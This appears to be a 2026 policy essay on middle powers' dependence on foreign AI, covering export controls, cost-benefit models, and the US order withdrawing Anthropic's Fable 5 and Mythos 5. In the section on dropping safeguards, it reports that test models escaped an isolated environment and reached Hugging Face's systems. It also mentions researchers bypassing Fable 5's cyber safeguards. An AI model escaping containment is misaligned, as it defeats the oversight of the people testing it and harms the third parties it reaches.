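This argument is weak in China's case because a seller gains lasting power only if the buyer lets its own industry decline. The Chinese government is putting close to $100 billion into domestic chip-making through one state fund alone, and it would hardly stop just because Nvidia resumed sales. Sales to China might even help Huawei abroad. If Huawei can't export because China needs all its chips, every Nvidia chip that reaches China frees a Huawei chip for a customer like Velmark.

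However, the ban has not kept Chinese models far behind. It has limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. That limit still matters in a war or an industrial race, where a country may want millions of copies of a model working at once.

### The new rule and the export programme

Renting, like smuggling, weakens a ban on chip sales, because a Chinese company that can't buy chips can rent them in a Malaysian data centre. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of processing performance, or about 760 of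 Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US commerce secretary considers these countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for passing chips on, according to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in 2025 that smugglers would move to other parts of Asia or to Latin America whenever Washington closed a route.

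Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need. Whatever the rule's purpose, it gives Malaysian customers a reason to rent chips from American companies instead of owning them, and customers who rent are easier to cut off.

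The US government also wants foreigners to buy more American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, which gives government support to groups of companies offering foreign buyers a full package of chips, models and applications. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule, still described the country as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

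Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, questions whether the US government can do this well. Its export lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and EXIM Bank, are hard to use for this purpose. Good products attract buyers without much official help, but unpredictable policy puts buyers off, and many no longer see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The memo suggests offering foreign governments assured access to frontier AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security, but few would accept such an offer from a seller they didn't trust.

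The main weakness in the case for selling chips to create dependence is that customers give up their alternatives only if they expect the supply to continue. The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on chip sales since January 2025, which has given even friendly buyers a reason to keep looking for another supplier.

### Cheap foreign AI and the loss of suppliers and skills

Velmark's government saves money every year that it rents a foreign model instead of supporting a local company, but that company may have closed or changed hands by the time the country needs it. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites as a warning the British AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. It now considers the sale a major strategic loss, although at the time the deal looked like a vote of confidence in British AI. It is hard to know whether DeepMind would have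 reached the frontier without Google's money and chips. DeepMind also kept its headquarters in London, so Britain lost control of the company but not all of the skills.

Chatham House thinks committing to one superpower can be the most rational choice for a country that faces serious security threats or has little technical capacity. It describes the Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because they traded capital, energy and their geopolitical position for access. A country that commits may have to adopt its partner's standards, and it loses access to technology from the rival bloc. Velmark has only a port and a good university to offer, so it would get worse terms than the Emirates.

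Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for such countries. The government should get a written agreement on when the supplier may suspend access, and keep enough engineers to evaluate foreign systems and switch if the terms get worse. Both measures are cheap, but a country can easily neglect them while everything works. Its data formats, software and training gradually come to fit one supplier, so it loses the ability to leave even though nobody decided that it should.

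A firm can also trade later security for present gain. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes managers who see AI produce plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They stop hiring beginners and rely more on outside AI suppliers. The remaining staff spend more time checking output, the firm loses the people who know why its systems work as they do, and nobody trains their successors. Rohde calls the managers' mistake "capability masking" and the slow loss of skill that follows "capability erosion".

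The loss is easy to miss at first. Suppose a firm with 100 experienced engineers stops hiring juniors and loses 8 per cent of its remaining engineers each year. After one year it has saved the juniors' salaries and still has 92 engineers. After ten years it has 43, and a beginner hired then would need years to replace one of those who left.

Rohde's paper combines other people's studies and does not measure how common this is. The clearest experiment it cites is by METR, a research organisation, which found in 2025 that experienced programmers working on large projects took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, and a manager who thinks AI can do the work is now more likely to be right.

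Better AI weakens Rohde's point about masking but makes erosion a bigger worry. A firm has less reason to train people if AI does their work well, and without trained people it loses more if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the model.

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Most accountants would be slow at long division, but it doesn't matter because nobody can switch off their calculators from abroad. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines is in a similar position, at least until the model is too old to be useful. If a firm rents its only model, the provider can cut off its access.

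### Dropping safeguards to stay ahead

Governments that race for the best AI may give up a different kind of security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the belief that a country should remove AI safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. The US vice-president, JD Vance, expressed a version of this belief in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI made a similar case to the US government the next month, describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

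Abiri argues that dropping the rules makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down a lot, and the lead brings more security than the rules did. On the first condition, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On the second, Abiri cites studies that found regulation had little effect on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged innovation. Most of these studies concern environmental rules, however, and a factory that installs a filter can keep running, whereas a developer may have to delay a model until it passes a test.

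Whether the third condition holds depends on the possible harms. Abiri expects weaker rules to make cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation easier in the near term, and then to help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, competing countries might deploy AI that nobody can control. A country that dropped its rules would face these dangers at home, partly from its own companies' models.

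The reply is that falling behind also weakens a country's security. Egan expects the country that leads in AI to gain military and intelligence capabilities and to shape the rules for everyone else. A government that tests its models carefully could still be unable to defend its networks against a rival with better models. It would also have to accept whatever safety standards the leading country chose.

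An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose the country in the lead gains 5 points and its rival loses 5. Each country that drops its safeguards creates a risk of accidents that takes 3 points from both countries.

| Country's choice | Country's result if the rival keeps its safeguards | Country's result if the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 0 | −8 |
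| Drops its safeguards | +2 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, the country scores 2 points more by dropping its safeguards. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop them and end up at −6, when both would have scored 0 by keeping them. Supporters of racing are right that in this case restraint by one country alone would hurt it, so the two countries need an agreement that lets each check that the other is complying.

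If each country loses 6 points from the accidents instead of 3, each does better by keeping its safeguards even if the other drops them. Abiri's phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests the 3-point case, in which the countries trap each other. But the claim that deregulation fails "on its own terms" is true only in the 6-point case, in which a country would be wrong to drop its safeguards even if it were sure of gaining the lead.

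A recent accident shows that the risk is real, but not how large it is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped what it believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and they think any organisation could contain its AI better, even if it doesn't own a frontier model. Better containment would slow a developer very little, so it makes sense even in a race.

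A rule that delayed every model by six months would be much harder to justify to a government that feared losing the race. But a lead that lasts only months before open models catch up isn't worth much risk. The lead would be worth more if AI greatly sped up AI research, but the danger of losing control would also be greater. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that delay a model by days or weeks.

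### When an alternative is worth its cost

Velmark's decision about its own AI is easier to work out than a race, because it is mainly a question of insurance. Suppose the country uses a foreign model but could also pay 0.3 per cent of GDP a year to keep an alternative ready, such as an open model with its own chips and staff. If the supplier cuts Velmark off, the country loses 8 per cent of GDP without the alternative and 1 per cent with it. Keeping the alternative pays if the yearly chance of a cut-off, p, satisfies

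$$p>\frac{c}{L_u-L_p}=\frac{0.3}{8-1}\approx 4.3\%$$

where c is the yearly cost of the alternative, L_u the unprotected loss and L_p the protected loss. A government that expected a cut-off once in 20 years, or 5 per cent a year, should pay. One that expected it once in 50 years should not, on these numbers.

The answer changes as the country relies more on AI. If the unprotected loss grows by 20 per cent a year, it reaches 19.9 per cent of GDP after five years, and the threshold falls to about 1.6 per cent. The government that expected a cut-off once in 50 years should then pay for the alternative too. But this assumes that the alternative still costs 0.3 per cent and protects the country just as well. If its cost also grew by 20 per cent a year, the threshold after five years would be 3.9 per cent, only slightly lower than at the start.

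An alternative may also make a cut-off less likely, because a supplier gains less by threatening a customer who can leave. The Stanford memo mentions this deterrent effect, but it changes the threshold only slightly in the example. If having the alternative halved the chance of a cut-off, the threshold would fall from 4.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the alternative already prevents most of the damage.

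Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a cut-off with any confidence. The US order of June 2026 showed that allies can lose access without warning, so the chance is not close to zero, but one case isn't enough for a government to judge whether to plan for 2 per cent or 10. The 8 per cent loss is also uncertain. It is similar to the losses in the earlier coercion example when AI is as hard to replace as financial services. If open models could do most of the work, the unprotected loss might be only 2 per cent. With a protected loss of 1 per cent, the alternative would then be worth its cost only if the chance of a cut-off exceeded 30 per cent a year.

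### Why governments and firms keep too little

Even when the insurance is worth buying, the politicians who decide may benefit from going without it. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year. A government that scraps the alternative saves 1.2 per cent of GDP over a four-year term and has an 81 per cent chance of finishing that term without a cut-off. The chance of at least one cut-off over 20 years is 64 per cent, but other politicians will probably be in office when it happens. Voters also notice a new hospital sooner than an unused spare data centre.

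Some of the loss also falls on people who have no say in the decision. Suppose a company runs Velmark's port and would bear only a quarter of the damage from a cut-off, while the hauliers and shops that depend on the port would bear the rest. Keeping an alternative is then worthwhile for the company only if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 17 per cent. Firms also have less reason to pay for training, because they may lose a young engineer they have trained to a competitor that trains nobody. Similarly, Nvidia keeps most of the money from a sale to China, while the whole United States bears the risk.

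These are reasons for governments to pay for alternatives or require them, but governments face the same problem with one another. In the racing example, each country that drops its safeguards considers the 3 points of harm it does to itself but ignores the 3 points it does to its rival.

It is easy to overlook that scrapping the alternative is hard to reverse. Suppose Velmark gets on well with its supplier and the chance of a cut-off is only 2 per cent a year. Keeping the alternative saves an expected 0.14 per cent of GDP a year but costs 0.3 per cent, so it seems to waste 0.16 per cent. But relations could sour and raise the chance to 10 per cent a year. If Velmark had kept the alternative, it would be protected from the first day. If it had scrapped it, rebuilding might take five years at the same yearly cost, and the expected extra loss over those years would be 3.5 per cent of GDP.

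Keeping the alternative through the good years is therefore worthwhile if the chance that relations sour is more than about 4.6 per cent a year (0.16 divided by 3.5). A government that looked only at this year's 2 per cent would scrap it. The longer the alternative would take to rebuild, the stronger the case for keeping it, so engineers who would take ten years to replace deserve more protection than chips a country can buy again within a year.

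### When dependence is the right choice

Refusing foreign AI altogether costs a country much more than using it while keeping an alternative. If foreign AI adds 1 per cent to Velmark's GDP each year and carries a 5 per cent annual chance of an 8 per cent loss, the expected loss is 0.4 per cent a year. Velmark therefore gains by using the AI even if it can't afford any insurance against that loss.

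Small and poor countries often can't justify the cost of an alternative to dependence. Suppose Velmark has a GDP of $400 billion and the alternative costs $1.2 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Much of that cost is the same for a country of any size. A neighbour with a GDP of $40 billion would have to spend 3 per cent, and the alternative would be worth it only if the chance of a cut-off were above 43 per cent a year. That country should probably accept the dependence, or share the cost with others, and spend its money on clinics and schools.

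An alternative is also a bad buy if the same supplier can disable it. A national model that runs in an American company's data centre might reduce the loss from a cut-off only from 8 to 6 per cent of GDP. The yearly chance of a cut-off would then have to be above 15 per cent to justify the same cost. Spending the money on chips inside the country would do more good, even if they ran somebody else's open model.

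Waiting can be sensible too. Egan cites research showing that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A country that waits two years can therefore train a model as good as today's with about an eighth of the computing power, provided it still has people who know how.

Those people are the cheapest part of the insurance. A hundred engineers at $200,000 each would cost Velmark $20 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of its GDP. If they could reduce the loss from a cut-off by half a percentage point of GDP, by moving the hospitals to an open model a little sooner, they would be worth the money if the chance of a cut-off were above 1 per cent a year.

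## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. No government had previously cut foreigners off from an AI model they were already using, so until then governments had no earlier case to use when estimating their chance of losing a foreign model.

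### Ten days from wider access to none

Anthropic had been giving foreign institutions more access to its strongest AI. In early April it gave about 50 organisations Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. These partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also about to join.

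A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners could use it, for defensive work.

The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (11:21 p.m. in Paris). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

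Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software. A bank, for example, might send all its employees' questions through one account without recording who asked them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to control this indirect use as well as direct log-ins. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans.

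### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way past some of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had resorted to export controls only when it refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

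Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It argued that if that were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

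After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. If the tests were sound, foreigners could get almost everything the order denied them from other models.

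The administration's concern about security was probably real, though some observers thought it wanted to punish Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hostility over that refusal may well have made officials less patient. But two weeks after the June order, they also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, to hold back its next model.

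### From controlling chips to controlling use

US export controls on AI had previously applied to things that could cross a border. The Biden administration began with advanced chips and then, in the Diffusion Framework of January 2025, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-5 just below that threshold. The June order went further and controlled the use of a model that stayed on its developer's servers.

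| What the United States controlled | When | What a foreign customer keeps after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | From October 2022 | Chips already delivered, until they wear out |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | January 2025, never enforced | Any copy already in its possession |
| Use of a running model | June 2026 | Nothing |

Commerce imposed the control with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. As Just Security notes, the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without public consultation or published criteria.

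Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, and a regulation aimed at military intelligence services is an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Canada.

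It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

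The Commerce Department's best reply would be that a rival can train its own model on a model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its original code, but giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules, so it would be strange to treat a model's answers more strictly.

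Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. Answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled information. But the government could use that argument to ban the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they had failed.

The legal objections are strong, but they did not help foreign users while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left open whether they had been lawful. A company that receives a similar letter will still have to comply before contesting it.

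Contracts gave customers no remedy either, since a supplier rarely has to pay damages for obeying its own government. Companies often plan for a supplier's bankruptcy or a technical fault, but as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, their plans had not covered a working product that the law suddenly forbids.

### The return of access and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June Commerce partly relaxed the order, letting "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an engineer at a French power company could not.

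The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

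Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models, tell them quickly about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and provide staff and compute for government research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Foreign customers took no part in the talks and could not know which interests they covered.

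Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one by one.

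OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. After more government testing, the company announced on 7 July that anyone could use the model from 9 July.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that no such permission was required. That was legally accurate, since Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing and ruled out compulsory licences. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic turn down a request and lose its best model for two weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes critics who object that this informal system has no published criteria and no way to appeal.

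A delayed launch is easier for dependent states to overlook than a withdrawal, because nothing they already use stops working. The delay to GPT-5.6 was only about two weeks, much shorter than the lag of open models. But a government could lengthen such delays without switching anything off.

### How much foreign users lost

Some foreign users lost work. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their operations had to stop mid-task. Companies whose software automatically switches to the newest model were especially exposed.

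The withdrawal probably did little damage overall. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it. Customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using earlier that week, or switch to another company's model. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so the foreign institutions that had joined Anthropic's programme on 2 June should have kept the access they had been promised.

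The June order is some evidence of how likely Velmark is to lose access, but almost none of how much a cut-off would harm it. Most staff at Velmark's tax office might not have noticed losing a three-day-old model for less than three weeks, but the office would have been in serious trouble if the US government had withdrawn every American model for a year.

### Whether it was a kill switch

Europeans had long worried that Washington could remotely disable American technology through a "kill switch". The order came while the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release,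 but the order made no exception for Britain.

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. This time the United States acted alone, and its allies were among those it cut off.

President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. He was hosting the G7 summit in Evian that week and used it to look for a way around the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks with other leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, about giving the most advanced models to trusted partners.

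In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees with the talk of a kill switch. He argues that the order may have been justified or disproportionate, but that it was not a deliberate move against Europe. This seems right, because coercion in Clayton and colleagues' model starts with a demand. The US government asked nothing of France or Japan, and neither country could have kept the models by making a concession.

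The absence of a demand should give Velmark little reassurance. A country can reduce the risk of coercion by staying on good terms with its supplier, but good relations protected no one in June. The order also makes any future threat more credible, because it showed that the US government can cut off a model within hours and that the developer will comply.

Several American critics thought the order would hurt the United States. The administration wanted foreigners to build on American AI, and *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the order made this harder. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, warned in July that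 such improvised controls could help China. Chinese developers gained a selling point, although the Chinese government could also cut off foreign customers who rent closed Chinese models.

Rozenshtein, writing on Lawfare, a national-security law site, called the legal basis plausible but the facts "murky". He wanted Congress to decide when the government may withhold a frontier model and by what process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly blames the lack of milder remedies and of a standard way to judge a model's risks. Clear rules would help foreign customers plan, but a law could also make it easier for the government to exclude them, and published criteria would not help Velmark if they put it in a category that is denied access.

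### Encryption, GPS and Starlink

The United States has restricted foreigners' use of software before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies such as Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners because researchers published the methods and programmers abroad wrote their own software. American companies complained about lost sales, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

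That history is a good guide to open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but a poor one to Fable 5. A foreign programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper. Anthropic's customers had neither the model's weights nor a published method for building a comparable model, so they had to wait for Anthropic to restore access or for a competitor to catch up.

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel, because users depend on a signal that its owner can change at any time. Until 2000, the US military added errors to the civilian GPS signal that could put a position off by about 100 metres. American hikers and sailors got the degraded signal too, much as American customers also lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from Europe's decision to build Galileo that promises of access are never fully credible, even between allies. They expect the problem to be worse for AI, because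 its developers also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

Galileo also shows how long independence can take. The European Commission proposed it in 1999, and its first services began in December 2016. Europe could wait 17 years because GPS kept working. A country that started building its own AI only after losing access would not have that advantage.

With Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, a private owner made the decision. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first said that he had ordered coverage near Crimea switched off during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Reuters reported in July 2025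 that Musk had ordered coverage cut elsewhere, around Kherson, during a Ukrainian advance in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

Even by Musk's own account, one businessman decided whether an army could carry out an attack. The US Defense Department signed a contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine in 2023, which gave a government some say over the terms. The European Union had proposed its own satellite network, IRIS², before the invasion, but it did not order the network until December 2024 and did not expect full service until about 2030. Ukraine kept using Starlink because no other service could connect so many soldiers at the front.

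## How dependent states have responded since June 2026

Governments that want protection from another AI cut-off can't count on keeping their access while they arrange it, whereas Europe could use GPS while it built Galileo. They also don't know how good the models they could fall back on will be. Most responses since June 2026 are therefore bets on how AI will develop. Some would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and outside the Gulf, governments have paid for much less than they have announced.

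### Four futures for middle powers

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort these bets by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. They write for middle powers, countries such as France, Japan or India that have real economic weight but can't match the United States or China on their own.

Fast progress and a large gap lead to "Chokepoint World". A few companies develop AI that nobody else can copy, partly because they have learned to stop rivals from training on its outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to keep the strongest models from foreigners. The best option for some countries is then to supply something the United States can't do without.

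Going by their names, the other three futures cover the remaining combinations. In "Tiered Access", the gap is large but progress is slow, so governments have time to negotiate over who may use which model, and trusted customers have an advantage. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast but cheap models keep up, so nobody can withhold much, and countries that reorganise their offices and factories too slowly lose out. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small, so a country can do well by using ordinary AI better than its neighbours.

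In late 2026, open models are three to eight months behind the leading models, and the length of task that AI can handle doubles about every six months. This situation looks closest to Transform or Die, but that could change. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that if progress comes mainly from more compute, it may be faster and also harder to copy.

Governments and analysts have proposed seven main responses.

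| Response | Rough cost | Time needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model jointly | $500 billion over four years | About two years to reach the frontier | Small gap, or the United States withholds chips |
| Hold a chokepoint | Varies widely | A few years for a mineral, decades for chip-making | The leader finds a substitute |
| Host compute in return for access | Nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, mostly foreign money | One to two years | Chokepoint World |
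| Run open models at home | $3–5 billion for a very large cluster, far less for a small one | Months, if chips are available | Large gap |
| Adopt fast and manage dependence | Low | Months to years | Chokepoint World |
| Control selected layers | Several hundred billion dollars | 2028 to 2030 | Fast progress |
| Agree to prevent superintelligence | Lost trade and lost access to AI | Unknown | A superpower is already close, or the danger never comes |

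### A shared frontier model

Days after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* what a group of democracies would need to build a frontier model. The estimates are rough, and Leicht admits that the largest, for chips and data centres, could be very inaccurate.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
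| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Temporary compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The second item is meant to keep voters' support, and Leicht calls it "a package of bribes". Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. The cost to the likely members is roughly 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. Under the insurance rule used for Velmark, a country that could reduce its loss in a cut-off from 8 per cent of GDP to 1 per cent should pay that much if it expected a cut-off more often than about once in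 14 years.

Raising the money may be easier than getting the chips, because the US government could stop Nvidia from selling them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the members would withhold the lithography machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project. This would commit most of the members' leverage to a single project. If everything went well, the project might have a frontier model in two years. If that model turned out to be only slightly better than those available to download, the members would have spent $500 billion for little gain.

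Leicht doesn't expect any treasury to agree to this, and also rejects the cheaper compromise of a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that a second-best model wouldn't help if the United States withheld the best AI and that AI determined which countries were rich and safe. If the United States kept selling the best AI, importing it would be cheaper. This argument leaves out the case in which a supplier cuts a country off for a year and its hospitals need an adequate substitute. Even a small alternative also weakens a supplier's threats. Leicht is more convincing on the technical problem that followers need access to frontier models to copy them, so they may fall further behind if developers stop selling their best models.

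### Chokepoints and data centres

Winter-Levy and colleagues think a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain. But few countries can create a chokepoint quickly. Taiwan's position in chips, for example, goes back to investments in the early 1980s.

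Supplying minerals is a faster response. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, an Australian proposal, projects that a new refinery at Wagerup in Western Australia will supply about 32 per cent of the gallium that is independent of China by 2028–29. A second refinery at Pinjarra would raise Australia's share to 55 per cent. These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. Australia's advantage might not last, because former producers could restart their plants. But a refinery still earns money if the gap between AI models turns out to be small, so the country loses little by building it.

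A country with spare land and electricity can offer those instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht describes the deal as compute for access. The host gets a gigawatt of data centres built within one to two years, and in return the American developer promises the host's market the same models that American customers can buy. If the US government then planned to cut off the host's access, the developer would lobby against the order to protect its own investment. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a gigawatt at nearly $40 billion, most of which the American companies would normally pay.

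Leicht concedes that no existing deal includes such a guarantee. Britain's technology agreement with the United States is not encouraging. In December 2025 the Americans brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of its part of the data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with developers to agreements with Washington.

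Such a contract would not have helped in June, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. Anthropic would have kept its promise of equal treatment, and the host would still have had no model. The contract also wouldn't cover models that the government considers too dangerous for general sale. Leicht thinks that to get those models, allies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties to China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly warns that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Hosting is most useful in a world of slow progress and a large gap, where the main risk is that Americans get better terms than everyone else.

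### Australia's case for managed dependence

The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia should accept dependence and negotiate better terms. It rejects a proposal to spend up to A$5 billion on government-owned "AI factories" because the resulting models would lag behind the frontier, for the same reasons Leicht gives.

Under its plan, Australia would first ask Washington to exempt it from export controls on frontier models. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, provides a precedent. Under the pact, Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed licence-free defence trade. Australia would then ask developers for prompt access to new models, and make planning permission for data centres conditional on reserved capacity and stable prices. In return, it would offer minerals, sites for training American models, and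 help testing them for national-security risks.

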